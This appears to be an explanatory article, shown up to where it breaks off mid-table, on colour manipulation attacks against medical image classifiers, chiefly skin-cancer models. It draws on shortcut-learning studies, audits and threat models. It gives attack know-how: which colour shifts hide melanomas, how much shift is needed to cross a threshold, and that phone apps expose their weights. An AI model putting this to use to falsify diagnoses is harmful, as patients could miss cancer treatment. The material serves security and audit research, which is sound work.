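# Colour manipulation attacks on medical image classifiers

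## What the attack is and why a classifier's use of colour makes it possible

A colour manipulation attack is a deliberate change to the colours of a medical image that makes a diagnostic classifier give the wrong answer, while the image still looks ordinary to a clinician. A classifier is a model that assigns an image one of several labels, such as melanoma or benign mole. Classifiers exist for photographs of skin and the back of the eye, stained tissue slides, X-rays and other scans. They all take in colour or brightness along with the shapes a doctor would look at, so anyone who knows how a classifier responds to colour can use colour changes to influence its output.

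A colour manipulation attack produces an adversarial example, which is an input deliberately altered so that a model gets it wrong while a person would still judge it as before. Colour deserves separate treatment because it also varies widely without any tampering. Two clinics can photograph the same mole on the same day and get a yellowish picture and a bluish one, and a dermatologist would not suspect that either had been altered.

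### One image, from pixels to diagnosis

A dermoscopy image of a mole is taken through a specially lit magnifying instrument that shows structures below the surface of the skin. The image is a grid of pixels, each made up of three numbers, usually between 0 and 255, for the strength of red, green and blue. The relative strength of these three colours across the whole image is its colour balance, which depends on the lighting, the camera and the processing as well as on the skin.

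Nauta, Walsh and colleagues (2021), in *Uncovering and Correcting Shortcut Learning in Machine Learning Models*, trained a fairly typical skin-cancer classifier. They shrank every photograph to 224 by 224 pixels, which makes 150,528 numbers per image. VGG16, a neural network of a standard design, passes these numbers through a series of layers and outputs two probabilities that add up to 1, one that the lesion is malignant and one that it is benign. The classifier labels an image malignant if the first probability is at least 0.4. Nauta and colleagues set this threshold below one half to catch more cancers, accepting more false alarms in exchange.

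Write x for the original image and δ for the perturbation, the change that the attacker makes to it. To hide a cancer from this classifier, the attacker needs a δ for which

P(malignant | x) ≥ 0.4 but P(malignant | x + δ) < 0.4.

The size of δ needed to hide a melanoma depends on how far the image is from the threshold. The natural scale for that distance is the log-odds, ln(P / (1 − P)), on which the threshold of 0.4 is −0.41. A melanoma with a malignant probability of 0.6 is at +0.41, and one with a probability of 0.95 is at +2.94. If a shift in colour balance lowered the log-odds in proportion to its size, hiding the second melanoma would take about four times the shift needed to hide the first. Real networks do not respond linearly, but the cancers nearest the threshold are usually the easiest to hide.

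### Why training rewards the wrong features

Developers train VGG16 to recognise melanoma by supplying labelled images, without specifying what a melanoma looks like. An algorithm adjusts the model's internal parameters to reduce a penalty, usually the cross-entropy. For a single image, the cross-entropy is −ln of the probability that the model assigned to the correct label, so it is 0.11 if that probability was 0.9 and 2.30 if it was 0.1. The penalty depends only on this probability, not on which image features led to it. If warm lighting happens to accompany melanoma in the training images, relying on it lowers the penalty, just as relying on a ragged border does.

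*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) calls the general pattern shortcut learning. In a medical setting, a shortcut feature is a property that predicts the label in the training data but is not evidence of the disease. The paper's toy demonstration uses pictures of stars and moons. In training, the stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left and the moons at the top left or bottom right. A simple network sorted new pictures correctly as long as this layout held, but its accuracy fell to chance when the researchers moved the shapes around, because it had learned location rather than shape. Both features predicted the label equally well in training, so the training pictures did not determine which one the researchers intended the network to use.

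Ordinary testing misses the problem because developers usually measure accuracy on a randomly chosen part of their own data, where the images have the same accidental patterns as the training images. Geirhos and colleagues describe a pneumonia classifier that did well on X-rays from the hospitals that had supplied its training data but surprisingly badly on X-rays from new ones. The model had learned to recognise the hospital, for instance from a metal token on its scans, and could then predict pneumonia fairly well from that hospital's overall rate. Collecting more data does not fix this by itself, because large datasets also contain systematic patterns of this kind.

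*CAMEO* (2026) lists three shortcuts that recur in dermoscopy collections: the tone of the healthy skin around the lesion, the dark vignette that some devices leave at the edge of the picture, and rulers. Clinicians measure the lesions that worry them, so a ruler in the picture is correlated with malignancy even though it isn't part of the lesion. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) gives two other examples, the manufacturer of an MRI scanner and surgeons' ink marks on skin. The dyes in tissue slides can also create a shortcut. If the laboratory that sees the most advanced cancers also stains its slides a deeper pink, a classifier can use the pinkness to predict cancer.

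How much a model relies on a shortcut depends on how strongly the shortcut correlates with the label. *ICON decomposition* (2026) took a public set of 25,331 dermoscopy images, inserted an artificial artefact into varying shares of the melanoma images, and trained a series of models on the altered sets. The models' reliance on the artefact varied with the share of melanoma images that contained it.

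A shortcut feature is useful to an attacker because it can change while the disease stays the same. Geirhos and colleagues argue that adversarial examples are "at least partly" a consequence of shortcut learning. The next experiment supports that qualification.

### The calibration charts

Nauta and colleagues studied a colour-based shortcut in images from the International Skin Imaging Collaboration (ISIC) archive, a widely used public source. They used images of 2,506 malignant lesions and 19,298 benign ones. A coloured elliptical patch lies beside the lesion in 8,973 of the benign images and in none of the malignant ones.

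The patches are colour calibration charts, meant to guard against misleading colour. The survey *Incorporating Colour Information for Computer-Aided Diagnosis of Melanoma from Dermoscopy Images* explains the procedure. The photographer includes a target whose true colours are known, and software uses least squares to fit a matrix that maps the camera's red, green and blue values for the target to those true colours. Applying the matrix to the rest of the picture cancels the effect of the lamp and camera. As a side effect, a chart always indicates a benign image in the ISIC archive, where 41% of the images contain a chart and all of those are benign.

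To test whether their classifier had learned this rule, Nauta and colleagues edited the test pictures without changing the trained model. They erased charts from benign images by inpainting, in which a second network fills a hole with plausible skin. As a control, they inpainted random spots in pictures without charts, and most of the predictions barely changed. They also pasted charts into 361 pictures of malignant lesions, after discarding by hand those in which the chart overlapped the lesion. Finally, they used inpainting to remove the charts from the training data, retrained the classifier and repeated the tests. In the table, specificity is the share of benign lesions the model labels benign, and sensitivity is the share of cancers it labels malignant.

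| Test images | Measure | Original classifier | Retrained classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benign, with chart | Specificity | 0.999 | 0.999 |
| Benign, chart erased | Specificity | 0.788 | 0.993 |
| Malignant, unaltered | Sensitivity | 0.886 | 0.839 |
| Malignant, chart inserted | Sensitivity | 0.191 | 0.512 |

With a chart pasted into the images, the original classifier thus missed four cancers in five. The attack success rate is the share of attacked images that the model gets wrong, and it can include or exclude images that the model already got wrong before the attack. Including them, the rate is 81%. Nauta and colleagues report 69.5%, which is the share of all 361 images whose label flipped from malignant to benign. The same flips make up 78% of the cancers that the model had caught before the attack. Readers comparing studies therefore have to check which of these measures each study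 uses.

The experiment also shows how an ordinary test can overstate the performance of a classifier that relies on a shortcut. The original classifier had a specificity of 0.750 on the full test set but 0.537 on pictures without charts, where it wrongly classified nearly half of the benign lesions as malignant. The charts do not explain the whole gap, since specificity was still 0.788 after Nauta and colleagues erased them. The researchers suspect that charts tend to appear beside lesions that are plainly harmless anyway.

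Retraining on images without charts removed a known colour shortcut, but it did not make the classifier insensitive to colour. Inserting a chart still flipped about a third of its answers on malignant lesions. Nauta and colleagues tested whether the chart had simply covered something informative by inpainting the same area with skin. The large drops in probability did not appear, so the chart itself was responsible. Their tentative explanation is that a chart was now unlike anything in the training data and made the output unreliable. This does not explain why the output moved towards benign rather than in either direction.

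We can draw only limited conclusions from the numbers, because Nauta and colleagues used one network, retrained only its final layers and did not aim for state-of-the-art accuracy. They were also looking for a flaw in a dataset, without an attacker in mind. But charts are normal in skin photographs, and a clinician who noticed one would have no reason to object to it.

### A signature that nobody can see

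A developer can find charts and rulers by looking at the images, but other shortcut features can't be found that way. A recent example comes from photoacoustic imaging, in which a machine sends laser pulses of several wavelengths into tissue and detects the ultrasound that the tissue emits as it absorbs the light, producing maps of blood and oxygen. In *Photoacoustic device fingerprints induce bias in deep learning models*, Bender, Knopp and colleagues (2026) examined four machines of the same model and found that each left its own traces in the images, caused by broken sensors, electrical noise and differences in laser energy across the wavelengths.

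They then took scans of 295 people, 153 of them with narrowed leg arteries (peripheral artery disease), from two of the machines and applied a series of corrections to remove the traces. The visible artefacts became much fainter, but a network could still tell which machine had produced a scan, with an AUROC of 1.0. (The AUROC is the chance that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect model scores 1.0.) Even on a patch of 3 by 3 millimetres, about 1% of the image, the network scored 0.98 when it received all the wavelengths, compared with 0.74 when it received only one. The difference suggests that much of the signature lies in the relative strength of the wavelengths, the photoacoustic counterpart of colour balance.

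Whether such a signature does harm depends on how ill and healthy patients are distributed across the machines. Bender and colleagues measured the association between machine and illness with the phi coefficient φ, which is 0 if the two are unrelated and ±1 if either determines the other. For groups of equal size, a φ of ±0.5 means that three quarters of the people scanned on one machine are ill and one quarter of those scanned on the other. Disease classifiers trained on imbalanced data performed well on test data with the same imbalance, but increasingly poorly as the imbalance shrank or reversed. They tended to label people from one machine ill and people from the other healthy. This bias was already present at a φ of 0.25, and at 1 the models relied on the machine alone. Classifiers trained on balanced data performed steadily as the imbalance in the test data changed.

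Bender and colleagues attribute the effect to the relative difficulty of the two tasks. Telling the machines apart was trivial, whereas the disease task reached an AUROC of only about 0.77, so training favoured the easier signal. They also note that the two machines were different versions of the same model, so part of the signature may come from the version difference. The implication for colour is that clean-looking images from nominally identical equipment can still carry a shortcut feature, which developers have to test for.

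### The threat model

A threat model describes the attacker's goal, what the attacker knows, where they can intervene and what would reveal the attack. Colour manipulation attacks are evasion attacks in the taxonomy of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025), because the attacker alters the input to a trained model. Tampering with the training data is a separate category, called poisoning.

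An attacker may want the classifier to miss a disease, raise a false alarm or give one particular label out of many. A targeted attack seeks one chosen wrong label, while an untargeted attack accepts any wrong label. The two are the same when there are only two labels, because only one label is wrong. The distinction matters much more with eight possible skin diagnoses, since an untargeted attack on an image of a melanoma might produce the label of another skin cancer, and the patient would still see a surgeon.

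Attackers differ in how much they know about the model. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows the model's internal parameters and can calculate how the output responds to each of the 150,528 input values. Few outsiders have this access, and according to NIST, such attacks are mainly used to test a system against the worst case. In a black-box attack, the attacker sees at most the model's outputs. An attacker who can submit images may learn a probability for each or only the final label, and NIST notes that recent methods typically succeed with fewer than 1,000 queries. An attacker who cannot submit images can train a substitute, called a surrogate model, and design a perturbation that fools it, hoping that the perturbation will transfer, meaning that it will also work on the real target. Bortsova, González-Gonzalo and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Attack Vulnerability of Medical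 Image Analysis Systems*, consider this the most realistic case for medicine. Some attackers look for a universal perturbation, one fixed change that causes errors on many different images.

Colour also lets an attacker use knowledge that is much easier to get, namely which feature matters to the model. Anyone who has read Nauta and colleagues knows that a model trained on that archive with the charts left in is likely to associate a coloured ellipse with benign lesions. An attacker can use this without knowing the model's parameters, querying it or building a surrogate. NIST would class this as a grey-box attack, its category for partial knowledge, but that category mostly covers attackers who know a model's architecture or have data like its training data, and they need far more skill.

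An attacker can intervene at four points along the image's path to the classifier: the scene, the lens, the stored file and the network that carries the file. In the scene, the attacker can change the lamp or an object beside the lesion. At the lens, anything that tints the light tints the whole picture. The point of access determines which perturbations are possible. Someone who can edit or intercept the file can set every pixel to an exact value. Someone working on the scene or the lens cannot control exactly what the camera records, and the change has to survive different distances, angles and lighting. Broad changes of colour survive these conditions better than fine patterns do. Bortsova and colleagues cite a 2020 investigation that found more than 45 million medical images openly accessible on over 2,000 unprotected servers. Read access alone does not let an attacker alter these files,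 but the attacker could use them to train a surrogate model.

All of these attackers need the image to pass human inspection. Researchers usually express this requirement as a perturbation budget, a cap on the size of δ. The most common cap, ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε, allows no pixel value to change by more than ε. Another limits the ℓ2 norm, the square root of the sum of the squared changes, and a third limits the number of altered values.

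Such measures suit faint noise better than they suit colour. Raising the red value by 10 in every pixel of a 224 by 224 picture gives a largest single change of 10 and an ℓ2 norm of 2,240. Turning one black pixel pure red gives 255 for both. By the ℓ2 measure the faint warm tint is almost nine times the bigger perturbation, yet it would pass for the effect of a different lamp, while the red dot might catch the eye. A colour attack can be visible and still succeed, provided that it looks like something that happens in clinics anyway, which no norm measures.

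### Accident, attack and forgery

Colour also varies without an attacker. *Automated Disentangling Analysis of Skin Colour for Lesion Images* (2026) notes that classifiers often do worse when the skin colour captured in the images differs between training and use, and that captured colour varies with blood flow and the camera's white balance as well as with the patient. This accidental variation causes errors in both directions and sometimes has no effect. An attacker can make the same kind of change, but chooses its direction, its size and often the patient. Because the changes are of the same kind, a classifier that makes errors under accidental variation is also a promising target for deliberate changes. It may be impossible to tell from a single picture whether a change was accidental or deliberate.

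Bortsova and colleagues distinguish adversarial changes, which leave a diseased image diseased, from forgery, which removes signs of disease or adds them. A forged image can deceive the clinician as well as the classifier, and in a sense the classifier is then right about the image it received. In 2020 they thought forgery was the less likely threat because convincing fakes were hard to produce and control. That argument has weakened as image generators have improved. For example, the method in the 2026 work on skin colour can generate images of how a lesion would look under a different captured skin colour while limiting unwanted changes to scars and ink marks.

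In skin images, recolouring can be hard to distinguish from forgery, because dermatologists diagnose a mole partly by the browns, blues and reds within it. Shifting the colour of the whole image keeps the contrast between the mole and the skin around it, and people easily discount an overall tint. Fading only the dark areas inside the mole removes a sign of disease. The workable test is whether a competent clinician, looking only at the altered image, would still reach the original diagnosis. Because colour can be a sign of disease, developers cannot simply make a skin classifier ignore it.

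X-rays, CT scans and most MRI scans have no colour, so an attacker would manipulate brightness instead. Each pixel holds one value rather than the three in a colour image. The attacker can raise or lower that value across the whole image, stretch the contrast or slightly change individual pixels. Radiologists routinely adjust the brightness and contrast of scans, so an image that arrived slightly dark would raise little suspicion.

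## An audit of five skin-cancer classifiers: which colours sway them

Anyone who looks through the ISIC archive can see the calibration charts, but a classifier's dependence on overall tint is harder to discover because every photograph has some tint. In a May 2023 preprint, *Dissection of medical AI reasoning processes via physician and generative-AI collaboration*, DeGrave, Cai and colleagues looked for such dependences in five existing skin-cancer classifiers and described them in a dermatologist's terms. *Nature Biomedical Engineering* later published the study, but the figures below come from the preprint. The researchers wanted to help developers and regulators find faults, but their audit is also the clearest account of what an informed attacker could learn about how a diagnostic model uses colour.

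### The five classifiers

| Classifier | Origin | Intended images | Training images |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepDerm | Reproduction of a prominent 2017 academic model | Ordinary photographs and dermoscopy | ISIC archive and online sources |
| ModelDerm 2018 | Academic model; a later version has European approval | Ordinary photographs | Public and private photographs |
| Scanoma | Phone app | Ordinary photographs | Unpublished |
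| Smart Skin Cancer Detection | Phone app | Ordinary photographs | Unpublished |
| SIIM-ISIC | Reduced copy of the winner of a 2020 competition | Dermoscopy | ISIC archive |

The competition winner combined 90 networks and ran each on eight flipped or rotated copies of a picture, so one diagnosis required 720 network runs. DeGrave and colleagues retrained three networks of the same family and kept the eight copies. In cross-validation, their version reached an AUROC of 0.966, compared with 0.985 for the original.

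The audit required each model's internal parameters. The parameters of DeepDerm and ModelDerm 2018 were public, but the developers of several other well-known models declined to share theirs. Both phone apps contain the whole network in their installation files, so the researchers extracted the parameters from there. Anyone who installs an app of this kind therefore has the parameters needed for a white-box attack.

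None of the five classifiers performed satisfactorily to begin with when tested on 282 photographs from Stanford clinics, though this set probably contains a disproportionate number of difficult lesions. The photographs became public only after the researchers had obtained the classifiers, so the classifiers could not have been trained on them.

### How the counterfactual images were made

A counterfactual image is a realistic variant of an image, generated to change the classifier's output. If two variants differ only in how pale the skin around the mole is, and the classifier labels the paler one benign and the other malignant, then it is using the paleness.

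To produce such variants, the researchers improved an existing technique called Explanation by Progressive Exaggeration. It trains a generator, G, that takes a picture x and a target c between 0 and 9 and returns an altered picture G(x, c). The target stands for the output that the classifier should give, namely c/10 + 0.05, so c = 0 requests a malignant score of 0.05 and c = 9 requests 0.95. Training adjusts the generator to reduce a weighted sum of three penalties:

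L = L(realism) + 3 · L(similarity) + L(target).

The target penalty grows with the gap between the classifier's score for the altered picture and the requested score. The realism penalty depends on a second network, the discriminator, which learns to tell generated pictures from real photographs. The similarity penalty has two parts, both measured pixel by pixel. One penalises the generator for changing a picture that already has the requested score, and the other penalises it for failing to recover the original from an altered version.

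The earlier version of the technique gave similarity a weight of 100, which DeGrave and colleagues lowered to 3 so that they could see the alterations. An auditor wants changes large enough for a person to name, whereas most adversarial examples are meant to go unnoticed. Many counterfactuals also add or remove real signs of disease, such as dark pigment, so passing one off as the patient's own image would be forgery. An attacker would use them to learn which features affect the classifier's output and then change only those that aren't signs of disease.

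A generator can also mislead the auditor by changing features that accompany melanoma but have no effect on the classifier. DeGrave and colleagues tested for this by training a classifier on pictures without dots, then adding a red dot to the corner of every melanoma picture used to train the generator. In the earlier version of the technique, the discriminator compares a generated picture with real ones that have the requested score. The resulting generator altered the dot, so an auditor would have wrongly concluded that the classifier relied on it. The improved discriminator compares generated pictures with real ones of every kind, and its generator left the dot unchanged.

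The red dot is a negative control, a feature that the audit should ignore. A positive control is the complementary check, a feature that the classifier is known to use and the audit should find. *Testing concept-level audits of melanoma classifiers with diffusion counterfactuals* (2026) adds matched positive controls to this type of audit and makes its counterfactuals with diffusion models, a newer kind of image generator.

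DeGrave and colleagues trained ten generators, one for each classifier on each of two image collections. One collection had 20,260 dermoscopy images from the ISIC 2019 challenge, and the other had 889 ordinary photographs from Fitzpatrick17k, a set assembled from online dermatology atlases. Each generator took between a week and a month to train on a single consumer graphics card, so an attacker would not need a large budget for this step. The method can also be applied to other kinds of medical images. Google Research's *Using generative AI to investigate medical imagery models and datasets* describes a similar approach for eye photographs and chest X-rays.

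### What two dermatologists saw in the pairs

For each original picture and classifier, the generator produced one image that the classifier labelled benign and one that it labelled malignant. Comparing these two images with each other, rather than with the original, guards against changes that the generator makes regardless of the requested label.

The researchers first discarded pairs whose images fell on the same side of the classifier's threshold. Two dermatologists then looked for visible flaws, and either could exclude an image. An original stayed in the study only if its counterfactuals passed for all five classifiers. That left 100 dermoscopy images and 92 ordinary photographs, or 960 pairs across the five classifiers.

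The same two dermatologists judged the pairs independently. They did not know which classifier a pair came from or which image it had labelled malignant, and the software shuffled the pairs and randomly swapped the left and right images. For each pair, they said which image looked more like melanoma and recorded every difference they noticed. They described the first 100 pairs in their own words, and the team turned these descriptions into a list of standard terms for the rest. At the reported pace of about half an hour for 20 pairs, the full set would take one person about 24 hours.

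The researchers counted how often the dermatologists noted each feature and how often it was stronger in each image of the pair. They assigned a feature a direction only if it was stronger in one kind of image at least twice as often as in the other.

| Feature | Direction of its effect | Use by dermatologists |
|---|---|---|
| Darker pigment in the lesion | Malignant, except for ModelDerm on dermoscopy | Recognised sign |
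| More colours in the lesion | Usually malignant | Recognised sign |
| Blue-white veil over the lesion | Usually malignant, most prominent in SIIM-ISIC | Recognised sign |
| Pinker background skin | Benign or malignant, depending on the classifier | None established |
| Darker image, cooler colour temperature | Noted as influential for SIIM-ISIC only | None established |
| More prominent skin grooves | Benign for Scanoma and ModelDerm | None established |
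| Hair on the background skin | Usually benign in dermoscopy, mixed in photographs | None established |

Darker pigment in the lesion was the most frequent difference for every classifier on both kinds of image. This is reassuring, since a darker mole would worry a dermatologist. In one case Scanoma classified a benign lesion as malignant because of its dark, irregular pigment, and the dermatologists on the team said they would have biopsied it. ModelDerm's odd result on dermoscopy is probably due to its being trained only on ordinary photographs.

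Some of the doubtful features may carry a little medical information. Skin grooves and hair suggest where on the body a lesion lies, and grooves also change with age and sun exposure. But these features can also be shortcuts. Roxana Daneshjou, a senior researcher on the study, suggests in Stanford HAI's *Peering into the Black Box of AI Medical Programs* (2024) that hair could become a shortcut if many of the melanomas in a training set happened to lie on hairy skin. A lesion's surroundings can be surprisingly informative. In an experiment by Bissoto and colleagues, cited in *CAMEO*, a classifier trained on pictures with the lesion erased still beat a benchmark calibrated to dermatologists.

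Pinkness matters most for colour manipulation because an attacker can turn a picture pink with a lamp, a camera setting or a photo editor and leave the mole's structure intact, but cannot easily change the grooves in a patient's skin. The dermatologists distinguished pinkness from erythema, the redness of irritated or inflamed skin, because the pink often covered the whole picture evenly. DeGrave says in the Allen School's *More than skin deep* (2024) that it could come from the lighting or the colour balance. Pinkness appeared most often for SIIM-ISIC, where the dermatologists recorded it in the same direction in 42% of the dermoscopy pairs.

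The percentages do not measure how strongly a feature affects the output. A feature can appear in many pairs because the generator can change it easily or because people notice it easily. The dermatologists may miss a faint change that has a large effect, which is the kind of change an attacker would want to find. The audit also covers only features that occur reasonably often in its images, and DeGrave and colleagues give patches as an example of what it could miss.

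### Why a heat map misses a tint

Developers more often inspect an image classifier with a saliency map, a heat map of the regions that most influence its output. Such a map can show that a classifier relies on a ruler or an ink mark, but it is bad at showing reliance on a tint, because a tint isn't confined to one region.

If a pink cast over a picture of 224 by 224 pixels lowers the malignant score by 0.17, and every pixel contributes equally to the drop, each of the 50,176 pixels accounts for a change of about 0.000003. The map would show this as a faint, even tint, while the few hundred pixels at the edge of the mole, which matter much more individually, would appear bright. A viewer would reasonably conclude that the classifier was relying on the mole.

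DeGrave and colleagues tried three common ways of making these maps, and each adds to the problem. Kernel SHAP estimates the importance of a block of pixels by replacing it with the picture's mean colour. In a pink picture that mean is also pink, so the tint remains. GradCAM works at a coarse resolution and drops negative contributions, which push the score towards benign. Expected Gradients gives each pixel a positive or negative value, but they displayed all their maps without the signs, so the maps did not show whether a pixel raised or lowered the score. The researchers could tell from the maps only that the classifier might be concentrating on the lesion, and the three techniques did not always agree even on that.

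Saliency maps also cannot separate features that occupy the same pixels. A bright spot on the map could reflect a mole's darkness, its number of colours or its blue-white veil. Su-In Lee, who co-led the study, told the Allen School that saliency maps are enough for many purposes but poorly suited to the textures and tones of dermatology. A heat map centred on the lesion is therefore not evidence that the classifier is unaffected by the lighting.

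### Shifting the colour of 20,260 images

The counterfactuals depend on a generator and on what two people noticed, so DeGrave and colleagues checked the finding about pinkness without either. They used a formula to shift the colour of all 20,260 dermoscopy images and measured how each classifier's output changed. They chose colour because software can alter it precisely, whereas no reliable tool could add, say, an irregular pigment pattern without changing something else.

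The test used CIELUV, a colour space that the International Commission on Illumination standardised in 1976. It separates the lightness of a colour from its chromaticity, which is roughly its hue and strength. The conversion starts from three standard quantities, X, Y and Z, each a weighted sum of the red, green and blue light in a pixel. Y is the luminance. The chromaticity coordinates are

u′ = 4X / (X + 15Y + 3Z) and v′ = 9Y / (X + 15Y + 3Z).

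Doubling the light doubles X, Y and Z together and leaves u′ and v′ unchanged. CIELUV combines these coordinates with a lightness L\*, which runs from 0 for black to 100 for white:

u\* = 13L\*(u′ − u′ₙ) and v\* = 13L\*(v′ − v′ₙ),

where u′ₙ and v′ₙ are the coordinates of a reference white. Increasing u\* moves a colour towards red, and increasing v\* moves it towards yellow.

The preprint's results section refers to shifts in u′ and v′, but its methods section specifies u\* and v\*, with a shift of 20 units in varying directions. A shift of that size is possible only in u\* and v\*, because u′ and v′ are always below 1. The researchers chose 20 by eye, because the change was visible but still plausible.

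For example, a pixel of light skin with red, green and blue values of 200, 150 and 130 has an L\* of 66. Adding 20 to u\* and converting back gives about 219, 141 and 127, which makes the skin look pinker but no lighter or darker. This change would far exceed a small perturbation budget, yet a clinician might attribute it to the lamp.

The shift differs slightly from a real change of lamp, which would shift the chromaticity of light and dark greys equally. Because the formulas multiply by L\*, a fixed step in u\* is a larger step in u′ for a dark pixel than for a light one. The step in u′ is 0.023 for the skin pixel above and 0.054 for a brown mole pixel with an L\* of 28. The experiment thus tinted moles more than the skin around them, although DeGrave and colleagues are right that the shift resembles the white-balance correction inside a digital camera.

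The outputs moved in the directions expected from the dermatologists' records. Making images pinker shifted DeepDerm's scores towards benign and Scanoma's towards malignant. The largest mean change across all classifiers and colours was a fall of 0.17 in DeepDerm's output, on a scale from 0 to 1. Because the test changed only the colour, and changed it across the whole image, it confirms that a tint alone can sway these classifiers.

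### From a mean shift to a wrong diagnosis

A mean fall of 0.17 does not determine how many diagnoses changed. Suppose the threshold is 0.5. If every score fell by 0.17, only lesions that had scored between 0.50 and 0.67 would go from malignant to benign. If instead 17% of the images fell from 1 to 0 and the rest did not change, the mean fall would be the same, but all of those 17% would go from malignant to benign. The mean also includes benign look-alikes as well as melanomas, and a lower score for a benign mole does no harm. The preprint does not give the number of melanomas that the classifier caught before the shift and missed after it, which is needed to calculate an attack success rate.

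In their audit, DeGrave and colleagues applied the same set of colour shifts to every image. An attacker could search for the shift that changes the classification of one particular image, so the average may understate the danger to a chosen patient. The study may also overstate the danger, because clinicians might notice the altered colours. The researchers judged for themselves that the colours were plausible, and did not test whether clinicians unaware of the change would see anything wrong.

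The disagreement between classifiers limits the attacker more. A pink cast lowers DeepDerm's score on average but raises Scanoma's, so an attacker trying to hide a melanoma without knowing which classifier will be used may make it more likely to be flagged. These results suggest that what an attacker learns about one model's use of colour may not apply to another. The exceptions would be features that push most classifiers' scores in the same direction. The clearest of these is the darkness of the lesion itself, which a clinician would also use as a sign.

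### Contrast between the lesion and the skin

A tint changes the lesion and the surrounding skin together. *DDI-COCO* (2024) examines the colour difference between lesion and skin, using 656 ordinary photographs from Diverse Dermatology Images (DDI), the Stanford collection that DeGrave and colleagues also used for their 282 test pictures. The photographs cover 78 skin diseases and a wide range of skin tones, and laboratory tests had confirmed every diagnosis.

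To score a photograph, a labeller picked three points on the lesion and three on normal skin nearby, avoiding blood, scars and inflamed areas. The researchers averaged the colours of each group and applied a formula that web designers use to check whether text is legible against its background:

contrast = (Y₁ + 0.05) / (Y₂ + 0.05),

where Y₁ is the luminance of the lighter colour and Y₂ that of the darker one. Take a brown mole with red, green and blue values of 90, 60 and 50. Against the light skin of the earlier example it scores 3.8, but against darker skin with values of 120, 85 and 70 it scores only 1.5. Two labellers produced nearly identical distributions of scores.

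After dropping 14 images with abnormal scores, the researchers split the rest at the median into 314 high-contrast and 328 low-contrast photographs. They trained three networks of different designs on the ISIC 2019 images and tested them on both groups. All three did better on the high-contrast photographs. Their results for light and dark skin were almost the same when contrast was high, and most of the gap appeared when contrast was low. Low contrast may therefore explain part of the poorer performance on dark skin that other studies have reported.

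Further training on 80% of the DDI photographs nearly closed the gap between the contrast groups. On the remaining photographs, the AUROC for high and low contrast was 0.810 and 0.809 for one network, 0.822 and 0.819 for another, and 0.852 and 0.832 for the third. Each test used only about 130 images, so these remaining differences are too small to mean much. The narrowing of the gap suggests that the weakness came more from the training data than from the design of the networks.

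Despite its title, *DDI-COCO* measures a difference in luminance, not hue. The CIELUV shifts keep each pixel's luminance fixed, so they would not change the *DDI-COCO* contrast score unless a shifted colour fell outside the range the image file can store. The two studies therefore concern separate weaknesses, and a classifier could have just one of them. DeGrave and colleagues changed the colour of a picture and observed the change in the classifier's output, whereas *DDI-COCO* compares photographs of different lesions, and the low-contrast ones may be harder to classify for other reasons. Its results mean that an attacker might find more borderline cases among pale lesions on pale skin and dark lesions on dark skin, but they do not establish that lowering the contrast of a given photograph would hide a cancer.

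### Skin tone or lighting?

In the ordinary photographs, the second most frequent difference that DeGrave and colleagues' dermatologists recorded was darker background skin, which consistently went with a malignant label. It was most prominent for SIIM-ISIC, whose training images showed only light skin. The counterfactuals cannot show whether the classifiers respond to skin tone or to dim lighting, because a generator can darken a picture without distinguishing the two. Either response would be a problem for patients with dark skin, since camera makers have often tuned exposure and colour for light skin.

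Colour values in an image file are not a reliable measure of skin colour. *Evaluating skin tone scales for dermatologic dataset labeling* compared colour values from dermoscopy images with readings from a colorimeter, which measures skin colour directly, and found that they correlated poorly. It also found that an AI model's melanoma scores differed with skin tone, and that the Monk scale captured these differences better than the older Fitzpatrick scale, which many image collections use for their labels.

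*Automated Disentangling Analysis of Skin Colour for Lesion Images* offers a way to refine the audit. Its method starts from a version of the picture without colour and learns to describe the missing colour with a small set of nearly independent numbers, which a researcher can adjust one at a time. If one number corresponded to the lamp and another to the skin, an auditor could vary each separately and see which changes the diagnosis. But the method learns without labels, so its numbers may not match those physical causes.

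## Changing the colour balance of a whole image to hide a melanoma

DeGrave and colleagues measured average effects, but Xinyi Du-Harpur of King's College London and colleagues had looked at individual melanomas in an earlier letter. The *Journal of Investigative Dermatology* published it online in September 2020 and in print in April 2021. They built a classifier to tell melanomas from benign moles. Changing the colour balance of a melanoma image could make the classifier label the melanoma a benign mole, as could rotating the picture or moving it within the frame. Systematic changes in colour balance and rotation also affected the classifier's overall accuracy.

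The group then retrained the model on different data and saw similar weaknesses, according to Healio's *Researchers find flaws in convolutional neural networks for melanoma diagnosis* (2020), a news report on the letter. The original training set alone is therefore unlikely to explain the weaknesses.

Du-Harpur and colleagues called these changes adversarial attacks but said they could also arise by accident in a clinic. Healio reports that the accuracy of skin-cancer classifiers varied with whether the pictures came from an iPhone, a Samsung device or a digital camera, and that the researchers thought colour balance might explain part of the difference. If they are right, an attacker may sometimes need a colour shift no larger than the difference between two phones. The letter contrasts these colour changes with the best-known adversarial example, a photograph of a panda that a network classified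 as a gibbon. That attack used a calculated pattern of faint noise, which no camera would produce by accident.

Rotation is a less ambiguous test than changing the colour balance. A mole has no right way up, so turning the picture clearly doesn't change the diagnosis, but changing its colour arguably could, because dermatologists use colour as evidence.

A simple change of colour balance applies the same three multipliers to every pixel, one each for red, green and blue. Multipliers of 1.1, 1 and 0.9 would turn the light-skin pixel of the earlier example from 200, 150 and 130 into 220, 150 and 117, which is warmer. An attacker who chooses only three numbers has far fewer possibilities to search than one who can set all 150,528 values of a small image separately. This attacker will fail more often, but needs much less knowledge of the model.

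### How a tint crosses the threshold

An invented classifier makes the arithmetic clear. Suppose that it gives a melanoma a score of 0.8 on the log-odds scale, which corresponds to a malignant probability of

1 / (1 + e^(−0.8)) = 0.69.

Suppose also that the classifier has learned to associate redness with harmless lesions, and that its score contains the term −10 × (mean redness), where mean redness is the average red value of the picture on a scale from 0 to 1. Raising every red value by 0.1, or about 26 steps on the usual scale of 0 to 255, changes the score by −10 × 0.1 = −1. The score falls to −0.2 and the probability to 0.45. With a threshold of 0.5, the classifier now labels the melanoma benign, although the shape of the mole has not changed.

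The same shift would fail at the threshold of 0.4 that Nauta and colleagues used, because a score of 0.45 would still count as malignant. The table gives the smallest increase in redness that lowers the invented classifier's score to each threshold.

| Malignant probability before the attack | Score | Shift needed, threshold 0.5 | Shift needed, threshold 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 0.20 | 0.02 | 0.06 |
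| 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.08 | 0.12 |
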